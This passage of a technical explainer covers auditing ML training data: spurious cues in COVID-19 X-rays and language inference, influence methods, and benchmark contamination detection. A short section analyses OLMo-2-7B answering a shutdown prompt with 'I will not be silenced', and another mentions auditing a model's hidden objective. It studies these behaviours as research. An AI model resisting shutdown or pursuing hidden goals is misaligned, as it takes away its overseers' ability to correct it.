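Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models and models trained on the Spanish data had the same problem, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data came from the same region.

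Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the model's output changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

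Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen tested the effect of the source more directly in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022). They trained four kinds of network on infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, then tested the networks with the two sources reversed. The table shows recall, the share of infected patients the networks identified.

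| Source of infected / uninfected patients in training | Recall with the same sources | Recall with the sources reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish hospitals / COVIDx | 98–100% | 42–80% |
| COVIDx / Spanish hospitals | 84–94% | 4–8% |

In the second row, the networks missed nearly every infected patient, because those X-rays now came from the source they had learned to associate with uninfected patients. Networks trained on infected and uninfected patients from the Spanish collection alone had a recall of only 59–71%, but their recall on outside data was similar (57–72%). These figures are probably closer to the networks' real ability to detect infection.

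The researchers then blacked out everything outside the lungs, which removed the side markers and most other writing. This made little difference to networks trained on COVIDx, which combines several sources. They concluded that the cue was in the overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest X-ray data* reached a similar result using models that were each built to detect one specific kind of difference. The models found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

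This is consistent with the result on side markers, because a model can learn several cues from the same source, and removing one may leave enough of the others for it to give the same answer. An auditor who edits out the most obvious cue, retrains and sees no change shouldn't conclude that the model has learned to recognise the disease.

Testing at another hospital can also miss the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in data from new hospitals. If either is correlated with the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a model can pass the test by using it.

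Developers can find the main flaw in these datasets by counting labels by source, without computing influence scores. The count takes a few minutes if each image's source is recorded, and they can do it before training.

### Word overlap in language data

Influence scores are more useful when nobody has recorded the cue. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* applied them to language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model was trained on 10,000 sentence pairs and classified about 85% of ordinary test pairs correctly.

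In one example, the model correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". In the most influential training pairs, the two sentences shared many words but had nothing to do with managers or passives. One pair repeated "Because you're having fun", and another matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The model may therefore have learned that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, rather than how the passive works. If so, it would also wrongly accept that "The manager encouraged the secretary" follows.

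To measure this, the researchers plotted each training pair's influence against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive coefficient means the pairs with the most influence, in either direction, tend to have high overlap. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for test pairs designed to have complete overlap and 0.00065 for ordinary ones. When the researchers added "not" to some of the designed pairs, the overlap coefficient fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and the negation coefficient rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. The model seemed to rely less on overlap when negation was also present.

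A simpler explanation for part of this is that influence methods often favour training examples that resemble the query, so a query with complete overlap may bring up high-overlap pairs whether or not the model uses overlap to decide. The researchers acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model relied on it.

Retraining the model without the 10% of pairs that most supported each prediction lowered its confidence by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random 10% had almost no effect. This shows that the influential pairs mattered. Showing that overlap was the reason would have required removing or rewriting high-overlap pairs and comparing the result with removing other pairs of similar influence.

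### One defiant answer

A single trace is easy to over-interpret. Dagli and colleagues gave the language model OLMo-2-7B the start of a sentence about what it would do when humans tried to shut it down. The model continued, "not be shut down. I will not be silenced." Their attribution method, STRIDE, ranked advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown as the most influential training text.

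The text may have ranked highly mainly because it contains the word "shutdown". It tells contractors to keep working until they receive a written stop-work order. That sounds a little like resisting shutdown, so someone could easily read too much into it, but the text isn't defiant. The model may have learned the defiant tone from speeches or fiction, where "I will not be silenced" would fit.

The statistical evidence for the trace is also weak. In smaller pretrained models, STRIDE's scores correlated only weakly with the effects of retraining. Dagli and colleagues didn't test the scores by retraining OLMo-2-7B, so they didn't check whether removing this text would change the model's answer. Even if the ranking were right, one document wouldn't be enough to show that the model had learned a general link between being shut down and refusing. To show that, an auditor would need to test many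 prompts about shutdown, find a feature shared by the documents behind the answers, and retrain a model, probably a smaller one.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a more systematic method, called TURF, for data from the later stages of training. A language model first lists ten attributes of every training question and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary". When the audited model gives a bad answer, TURF retrieves 1,000 training examples with similar answers and counts how often each attribute appears in their questions. The most frequent attribute is the suspected trigger. As with the grey bench, the auditor should check that this attribute isn't common throughout the data.

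Auditors can also search training data for a broader pattern of behaviour. In an auditing exercise at Anthropic in 2025, teams searched a model's training data to find its hidden objective. A search like this doesn't depend on the ranking for one answer, but the auditors still need some idea of what to look for.

### When nobody knows the cue

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew or suspected the cue beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor doesn't. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each case, they made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They compared these models with normal ones using heat maps, rankings of training images by influence, and *concept scores*, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept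 the user has defined.

When the researchers knew the cue and tested for it, all three methods could detect the tag, but heat maps and concept scores struggled with the blur. Heat maps also often highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. When the researchers didn't know the cue and the test images didn't contain it, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

For the influence rankings, this result is partly due to the measure. Adebayo and colleagues calculated the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, which doesn't capture whether those images contain a tag. A person looking at the images might have noticed the tag.

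They also tested this by asking 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
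|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw influential training images gave the same median rating to good and faulty models, whether or not they knew about the spurious cues. Only people who saw concept scores and had been told about the cues clearly rejected the faulty model.

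*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It tests whether an explanation contains useful information by checking whether it differs between models that use a cue and models that don't. But an auditor usually has only the deployed model and no clean version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to rank training images using a test image that contains the suspected cue, but in the sheep experiment, Bacha and George found the red square using an image of a sheep without one. Their heat map also shows the analyst where to look in the training photo, which a list of images doesn't. However, they already knew about the square, and nobody has yet shown that people who don't know the cue would do better with these maps than the participants in the 2022 study did.

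Expectations can also mislead an analyst. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls it unscientific to judge an influence method by looking at the examples it retrieves, partly because people tend to see what they expect. *HIVE* (2021) found a similar bias in people who were shown explanations of image classifiers' predictions. They tended to believe the predictions even when the classifiers were wrong.

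Bacha and George's choice of method carries some of this risk. They preferred cosine similarity to influence functions partly because it retrieved images that made sense to people, whereas influence functions often returned odd or mislabelled ones. This makes the results easier to interpret, but not necessarily more accurate.

An auditor can reduce the bias by mixing the influential examples with random ones from the same class and asking someone who doesn't know which are which to describe any differences. The auditor should then test the suggested feature on errors that weren't used to find it. If the auditor considers 40 irrelevant features, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

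### Cues spread over many examples

Some cues are hard to trace because so many examples teach them that none stands out. In the tomato table, 1,710 of the 1,800 bench photos show blight. If the firm deletes the 100 most influential of those 1,710, the share of bench photos showing blight falls only from 95% to 94.7%. Retraining would probably change very little, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the bench didn't matter.

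A cue can also be spread across the whole image, like the contrast in the COVID-19 X-rays, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. In an experiment in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), networks picked up uniform noise in their earlier layers and a red square in their later ones. An auditor who examines only the last layers might therefore miss a diffuse cue.

One answer is to estimate influence for groups of examples. The firm could add up the scores of all the bench photos and compare the total with the total for the garden photos. *Groups Don't Move as One* notes earlier research which found that such totals can rank groups well and still be badly wrong about the size of their effects. The totals are therefore good enough for choosing which group to remove in an experiment, but not for predicting the result.

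The auditor still has to decide how to form the groups. *Concept Influence* (2026) groups training texts by meaning and attributes the model's behaviour to those groups. It also replaces the single test prompt with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, because scores based on one prompt tend to favour texts worded like that prompt. In the shutdown example, the auditor would look for the kinds of text that make the model more defiant in general.

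*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) groups examples by when the model saw them. The researchers divided training into ten stages, estimated how much each contributed to the model learning a known spurious feature, and retrained without the worst stages. This could help when a bad batch of data arrived at a particular time. But if the firm shuffles its photos, every stage will contain some with benches, so a model retrained without one stage will still learn the same thing from the rest.

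### Repairing the data

Once the auditor knows the cue, the simplest repair is to delete photos until the cue no longer predicts the label, but this can discard most of the data. For half of the photos on each background to show blight, the tomato firm could keep only 90 photos of each label with a bench and 290 of each without, or 760 of its 4,000 photos. Replacing the backgrounds or photographing more blighted leaves in gardens would waste much less data.

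*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) selects the data more precisely. It uses datamodels, which learn from many training subsets (see the section on influence), to choose training data that improves accuracy on the groups where the model does worst. It is designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary data and to work without group labels for the training examples, which helps if the firm hasn't recorded which photos contain a bench. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several ways of correcting models, and all but one needed group labels.

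Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, also found the exceptions, but without estimating influence. He altered every training input slightly and checked which of the finished model's predictions changed. Predictions are stable for examples that match the cue, because the model classifies them by one shared rule, and fragile for the exceptions, which it has to fit one by one. Kumar used the fragile examples to rebalance the training data for Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

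All these repairs need some examples that break the pattern. The tomato firm has 380 such photos, but the first COVID-19 dataset had none, so no selection or weighting of its X-rays could separate the disease from the source. The researchers would need new X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals.

### Using the cues to identify a dataset

A spurious correlation can also be evidence of where a model's training data came from. If only one public collection of tomato photos has blighted leaves on grey benches, a model that associates grey benches with blight may well have trained on that collection.

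Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues developed this idea for text classifiers in *idSCD* (2026). Their method trains a reference model on the dataset in question. For both this model and the audited model, it measures how strongly each of many keywords is associated with each label. A high correlation between the two sets of associations suggests that the audited model was also trained on the dataset.

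On average, the method did better than four existing membership inference methods in tests on models that identify emotions, writers' native languages, and sections of medical papers. The improvement was largest when the datasets had distinctive vocabulary. This suggests the method's main limit, which is that two datasets with similar language will leave similar traces. The auditor needs a copy of the suspected dataset and access to the audited model's weights.

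## Auditing a model whose training data is closed

Most companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so an outside auditor can't search the data or retrain the model on only part of the data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the developers of the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their training data. An auditor can only send text to such a model and study its output, which may include the probability of each token.

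A correct answer is weak evidence of a leak, because a good model answers many questions correctly without one. The auditor needs an output that a model without the leak would be very unlikely to produce. For example, a model may compute the product of 17 and 23 without having seen the answer, but it can't derive the exact wording of an exam question from the question's number alone.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

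OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a search for outputs of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The descriptions and fixes are public, and many developers train models on these projects.

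The first clue was that OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning said the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model then added it. Django did introduce it in version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes or later code, and may not have seen the benchmark itself. This is still leakage, because a programmer fixing the problem at the time would not have had that information.

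OpenAI then built an automated system to look for more cases in three companies' models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it worked as follows:

1. Another model, GPT-5, received the task's ID, description, original fix and tests.
2. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, and adapt its approach after each turn.
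3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the target had produced, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. This was necessary because GPT-5 had the answer and could have leaked it in a hint.
5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

OpenAI published one example for each model, and some are more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and a request for the task's text and fix. It returned a close version of the description and the correct change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. It must have learned the fix in training, but perhaps from GitHub, since the task's ID contains the number of the original change on that site.

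Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those four lines, although OpenAI describes them as the change that the fix introduced. A model receives the old code, including these lines, during the test anyway. The example therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised some of Astropy, but not that it had memorised the fix.

GPT-5.2 received part of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the right check, for a missing username or password. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the check at the start of the method. In the real fix, the check comes after the code has looked for the username in a second place. A good programmer could have guessed much of this from the description.

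OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. It gave examples but no contamination rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 tasks leaked into each model's training data or which models' scores benefited most.

### Faulty tests and a second benchmark

The audit also found that many tasks were faulty, which is a separate problem. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The rate of serious faults among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since o3 could usually solve those.

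A faulty test can help reveal contamination, even though faulty tests usually lower scores and contamination raises them. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never gives that name. Most correct solutions will fail, so a model that passes either guessed the name or had seen it before.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its automated probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. An automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about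 30% of the tasks were broken.

The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the pipeline's count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 broken tasks had tests that checked too little, which would make them easier to pass. So at least 26 of the broken tasks it passed had faults that should have made them harder. The model may have inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the fixes in training. Nobody can tell which from the pass rate alone, but these tasks would be a good place to look for leaks.

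Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Finishing the question

An auditor can also test recall by giving a model the start of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of models, which had done very well on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and counted how often it produced the remaining 40% exactly.

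| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

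This is strong evidence because the comparisons rule out two other explanations. Llama would have completed more of the problems if their endings were easy to guess, and Qwen should have completed some of the newer ones if it were simply better at completing mathematics problems. However, the results depend on how much of each problem the model is shown. With 80% of each problem, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because many problems end in stock phrases. Qwen completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so an auditor can't assume that a benchmark leaked just because it is old.

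The leak had also affected research on training methods. Reinforcement learning has a model write several answers to a problem, gives each a reward, and adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5's scores rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while the same training did little for Llama.

Wu and colleagues reproduced this result on MATH-500 and then tested whether it held on new problems. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, and trained the Qwen model on 700 problems of a given length, keeping 300 for testing. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but any improvement with random rewards was small and unstable, and shrank as the problems got longer.

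They attribute the difference to the training method's limit on each change in a token's probability, which is 20% in either direction in their example. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards don't push it consistently either way. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect, and on average random rewards push the token's probability up. Memorised answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards can reinforce them.

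Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format used in training. Without that format, the original model already scored about as high as the trained one. Long sums with decimal answers also differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, so training on fresh competition problems would have been a better control. The evidence that MATH-500 leaked is stronger than the evidence that the leak explains the random-reward results.

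### Judging a text by its probability

Many leaked questions leave too weak a trace for the model to recite them. If the auditor can get token probabilities, a standard membership inference test works like this:

1. The auditor gives the model the text and records how probable it found each token, given the tokens before it.
2. A program averages the logarithms of these probabilities. A higher average means the model found the text less surprising.
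3. The program adjusts for how predictable the text is anyway. It might compare the result with that of another model, with a reworded copy of the text, or with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. A method called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, because unseen text tends to contain more surprising words.
4. If the result is above a threshold, the program flags the text as probably seen. The auditor sets the threshold using texts that the model is known not to have seen.

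It is difficult to tell from a text's probability whether a model was trained on it, because a simple text can have a high probability even if it wasn't in the training data, and a difficult one can have a low probability even if it was. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and tested three common assumptions behind the detection methods. Methods based on these assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on data from models' original training.

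Some methods for detecting training data look much more accurate in published tests than they are, because the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. Researchers often use articles from before a model's release as seen texts and later articles as unseen ones, so a program could separate the two groups by the events they mention. *Excess Separability* describes research in which a classifier did well on data divided by date without querying the model. High accuracy on data like this doesn't show that a method can detect whether a model was trained on a text.

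*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tested the methods on OLMo 2, an open model, under controlled conditions. They worked better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, compared with unseen posts from the same site, and on texts the model had seen repeatedly. For most other texts, any useful threshold produced too many errors to justify claiming that the model had trained on a particular document.

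### Why one flagged question proves little

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked, and a test flags 60% of leaked questions and 10% of clean ones. Those rates would be optimistic for many of the methods above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flagged questions had leaked, so any one flag has a 76% chance of being wrong. For 90% of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about 3 of the 950 clean questions instead of 95.

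With the same flags, it is much easier to show that a benchmark leaked than to show which of its questions did. A clean benchmark would produce about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 125 flags would be 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number. A count that high would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

But this calculation assumes that the test wrongly flags 10% of clean questions *of this kind*. If the benchmark's style is unusually predictable and the true rate is 12.5%, a clean benchmark will also produce about 125 flags. To measure the true rate, the auditor needs unseen questions that closely match the suspect ones, and usually doesn't have any.

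### Testing for the published order

The order test compares the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself, so it doesn't need matching questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces the test for benchmarks whose questions are in an arbitrary order, as many are. A model should consistently assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders only if it was trained on the file and memorised which question follows which.

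1. The auditor joins the questions in their published order and measures how probable the model finds the whole text.
2. A program shuffles the questions at random, many times, and measures the probability of each version.
3. The auditor counts how many shuffled versions score at least as high as the published one.
4. The *p*-value is (that count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If 3 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the published order, then *p* = (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme in about 4 of every 1,000 audits. The chance that the model is clean also depends on how likely a leak was before the test, so a *p* of 0.004 doesn't mean that chance is 0.4%. An auditor who runs 250 such tests on clean models should expect one result this extreme.

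With 999 shuffles, *p* can't fall below 0.001. Oren and colleagues' faster version divides the questions into blocks, usually 50, and shuffles them within each block. It then uses a *t*-test to check whether the model tends to assign a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffle. This can give very small *p*-values without millions of shuffles.

To see what the test could detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The test missed the three sets that appeared once and found the seven that appeared 10 or more times, each with a *p*-value below one in ten billion. In further runs, it began to detect sets reliably at about four copies.

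They then tested open models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result was *p* = 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Because they had run dozens of tests, they described this as on the edge of significance. They also checked BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical research papers, and found no significant results on the benchmarks they reported individually. This was a useful control, because a low *p*-value for a model that couldn't have seen the questions would have meant that the order of the questions wasn't arbitrary.

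The questions in at least 14 of the test files in MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, probably weren't in arbitrary order. The same problem could affect the results of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the order test on several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination in all but one. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQuAD, which groups questions about the same passage together. A model could easily assign that order a higher probability without having seen it, because each question helps to predict the next.

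The order test also misses leaks that don't preserve the order. If a developer turns each question into a separate training example and shuffles them, as is common in fine-tuning, the model has no published order to memorise. The test would also have been of little use for the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data.

### Strings and wordings planted in advance

Benchmark makers can make later audits easier by putting a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can search for the string and remove those files before training. If they don't, a model may learn the string, and an auditor can test whether it did.

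The benchmark's makers can generate 1,000 random strings, publish one at random, and keep the other 999 secret. The auditor can later measure the probability a model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

A *watermark* spreads the evidence over many questions. For each of 400 questions, the benchmark's makers could write two equally natural versions and toss a coin to decide which to publish. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should assign a higher probability to the published version about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10. If it does so 240 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The makers have to keep the unpublished versions secret, or a later model may train on both.

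These methods give unusually clear evidence because the makers know the choice was random. But a canary shows only that some text containing the string got into the training data, and that text might be a web page about the benchmark rather than the benchmark itself. Someone can also copy the questions without the string, and rewording them may remove a watermark. Neither method helps with benchmarks already published without a canary or watermark, because unmarked copies will remain in circulation.

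### Adding another example

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which is based on how models respond to examples in a prompt. If a model hasn't seen a dataset, an example from it usually helps the model predict another item, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model memorised. CoDeC doesn't require planted text or a dataset whose order is arbitrary.

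1. The auditor measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens.
2. The auditor puts another random item from the same dataset in front of it and measures again.
3. If the average falls, the item counts towards contamination.
4. After repeating this for the whole dataset, the auditor calculates the percentage of items that counted.

For example, if the extra item lowers the average for 85 of 100 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset because some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, although most scored below 20%.

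In the main test, CoDeC almost perfectly separated datasets seen in training from unseen ones. However, many of the seen datasets were large collections of ordinary training text, while the unseen ones included new benchmarks and news, so some of the separation may have come from differences in the kind of text.

Their fine-tuning experiment shows another limit. After they trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a kind of data, which is useful, but they acknowledge that it can't prove a model trained on a particular dataset. A developer's model could get a high CoDeC score from training on a benchmark's practice questions, which is usually allowed.

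### How often the tests are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

*LLM Dataset Inference* combines several weak membership scores for each item, then tests whether the combined scores point to membership more strongly for the suspect dataset than for a matching set of unseen items. *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* is for auditors who have no such set. It trains a small model to write imitation endings for the suspect texts, which then serve as the unseen items. It also trains two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the imitations, one using only the text and the other also using the audited model's probabilities. If the probabilities improve the classification, the audited model was probably trained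 on the real text.

The table combines the study's results by type of data. It counts inconclusive CoDeC scores as wrong.

| Method | Pythia models, ordinary training text | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 (53%) |
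| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

The OLMo 2 results look better than they are, because only 3 of the 18 cases involved data that the model had trained on. An auditor who answered "not trained on" every time would have been right 15 times. LLM Dataset Inference produced six false positives: it flagged the training questions of both MMLU and the reading test DROP for all three sizes of the model, though OLMo 2 had trained on neither set. The method used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen items, and these probably differed from the training questions in difficulty or style.

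Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because benchmarks are small. With only 2,000 texts, the small model wrote poor imitations. On web text, the text-only classifier could tell these imitations from the real endings with an AUC of about 0.88, so the audited model's probabilities could add little information. When a model trained on nearly all of the data wrote the imitations, that AUC fell to about 0.55, and correct results on the Pythia models rose from 12 to 23 of 32.

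CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia cases, although the models had trained on only half of them. It couldn't distinguish the training portion of a collection from the test portion, which an auditor must do when a developer has legitimately used a benchmark's training portion.

Zarzecki and colleagues also compared models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data isn't fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K practice questions for every family except Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Gemma 3 probably didn't train on those questions. They may be right, but the missing flag is weak evidence because the method had missed the medical training set MedQA-USMLE in all seven models they tested.

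### Leaks that these tests miss

Translation can hide a leak from a test that uses only the original language. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, along with English training data. The models' scores on the English test rose:

| Model | Without the translations | With all the translations |
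|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

On the English questions, a version of Min-K% had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44, which is no better than guessing. A second method, which checks whether a model has memorized the original position of an answer, gave a clear signal only for Llama and, at the lowest level of exposure, for Gemma.

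Some of the gains may have come from additional training on multiple-choice questions in general, since the researchers didn't train a comparison model on other Arabic questions. Gemma initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may partly have learned how to answer in the right format. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can train on every question in a test without an English-only check detecting it.

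Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose sharply in some of the contaminated models, but a model that is competent in the subject will also give consistent answers, so the result is hard to interpret without an uncontaminated version of the model for comparison.

Later training can also weaken the signal, as it did when Schaeffer and colleagues continued training their contaminated models on fresh text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* calls it "alarmingly easy" to evade detection in models trained to reason at length. In one of its two scenarios, a base model goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

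But reinforcement learning doesn't always hide a leak. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning made contamination easier to detect, because the model's reasoning about rewarded test questions became less varied. Both findings may hold, since a leak from before reinforcement learning may fade during it, while test questions used in reinforcement learning may leave a new trace. An auditor who doesn't know when a leak happened should look for both kinds of trace.

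### What the auditor can report

| Result | What the auditor can say | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites an unguessable detail without a hint | It trained on that text or a copy of it | The text came from its original source, not the benchmark |
| It completes many old questions exactly, but no new ones | Many of the old questions were in its training data | It could have solved them anyway |
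| The order test gives *p* = 0.004 | There is good evidence that it trained on the file in its published order | The order wasn't arbitrary, or this was one of many tests |
| A published canary ranks first of 1,000 | Text containing the canary was probably in its training data | The benchmark's questions weren't |
| Dataset inference gives a low *p*-value | It finds this dataset more familiar than the comparison set | The two sets differ in difficulty or style |
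| CoDeC gives a score above 80% | It is unusually familiar with this kind of data | It trained only on similar data or practice questions |
| A membership test flags one question | The question deserves a closer look | The flag is a false alarm |

None of these results shows how much a leak raised the score. Measuring that takes the comparisons described in the section on leaked scores.

A model may have been trained on a question even if an auditor can't get it to recite that question. The auditor may not have found the right prompt, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite long passages. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models recited text only if it was repeated in the training data, and larger models and longer prompts produced more recitation. A model may never recite a question that appeared once or twice, but in the Hubble experiments a single copy was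 sometimes enough to raise accuracy.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a benchmark leaked, and uses a test that detects 40% of leaks and falsely flags 5% of clean benchmarks. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a leak falls only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.475), or 39%.

A negative result is more useful if the auditor knows what the test would have detected. Oren and colleagues had tried their test on planted copies, so they could conclude that the models they audited were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. These copies were exact and in the published order, so the conclusion doesn't cover paraphrases, translations or shuffled questions.
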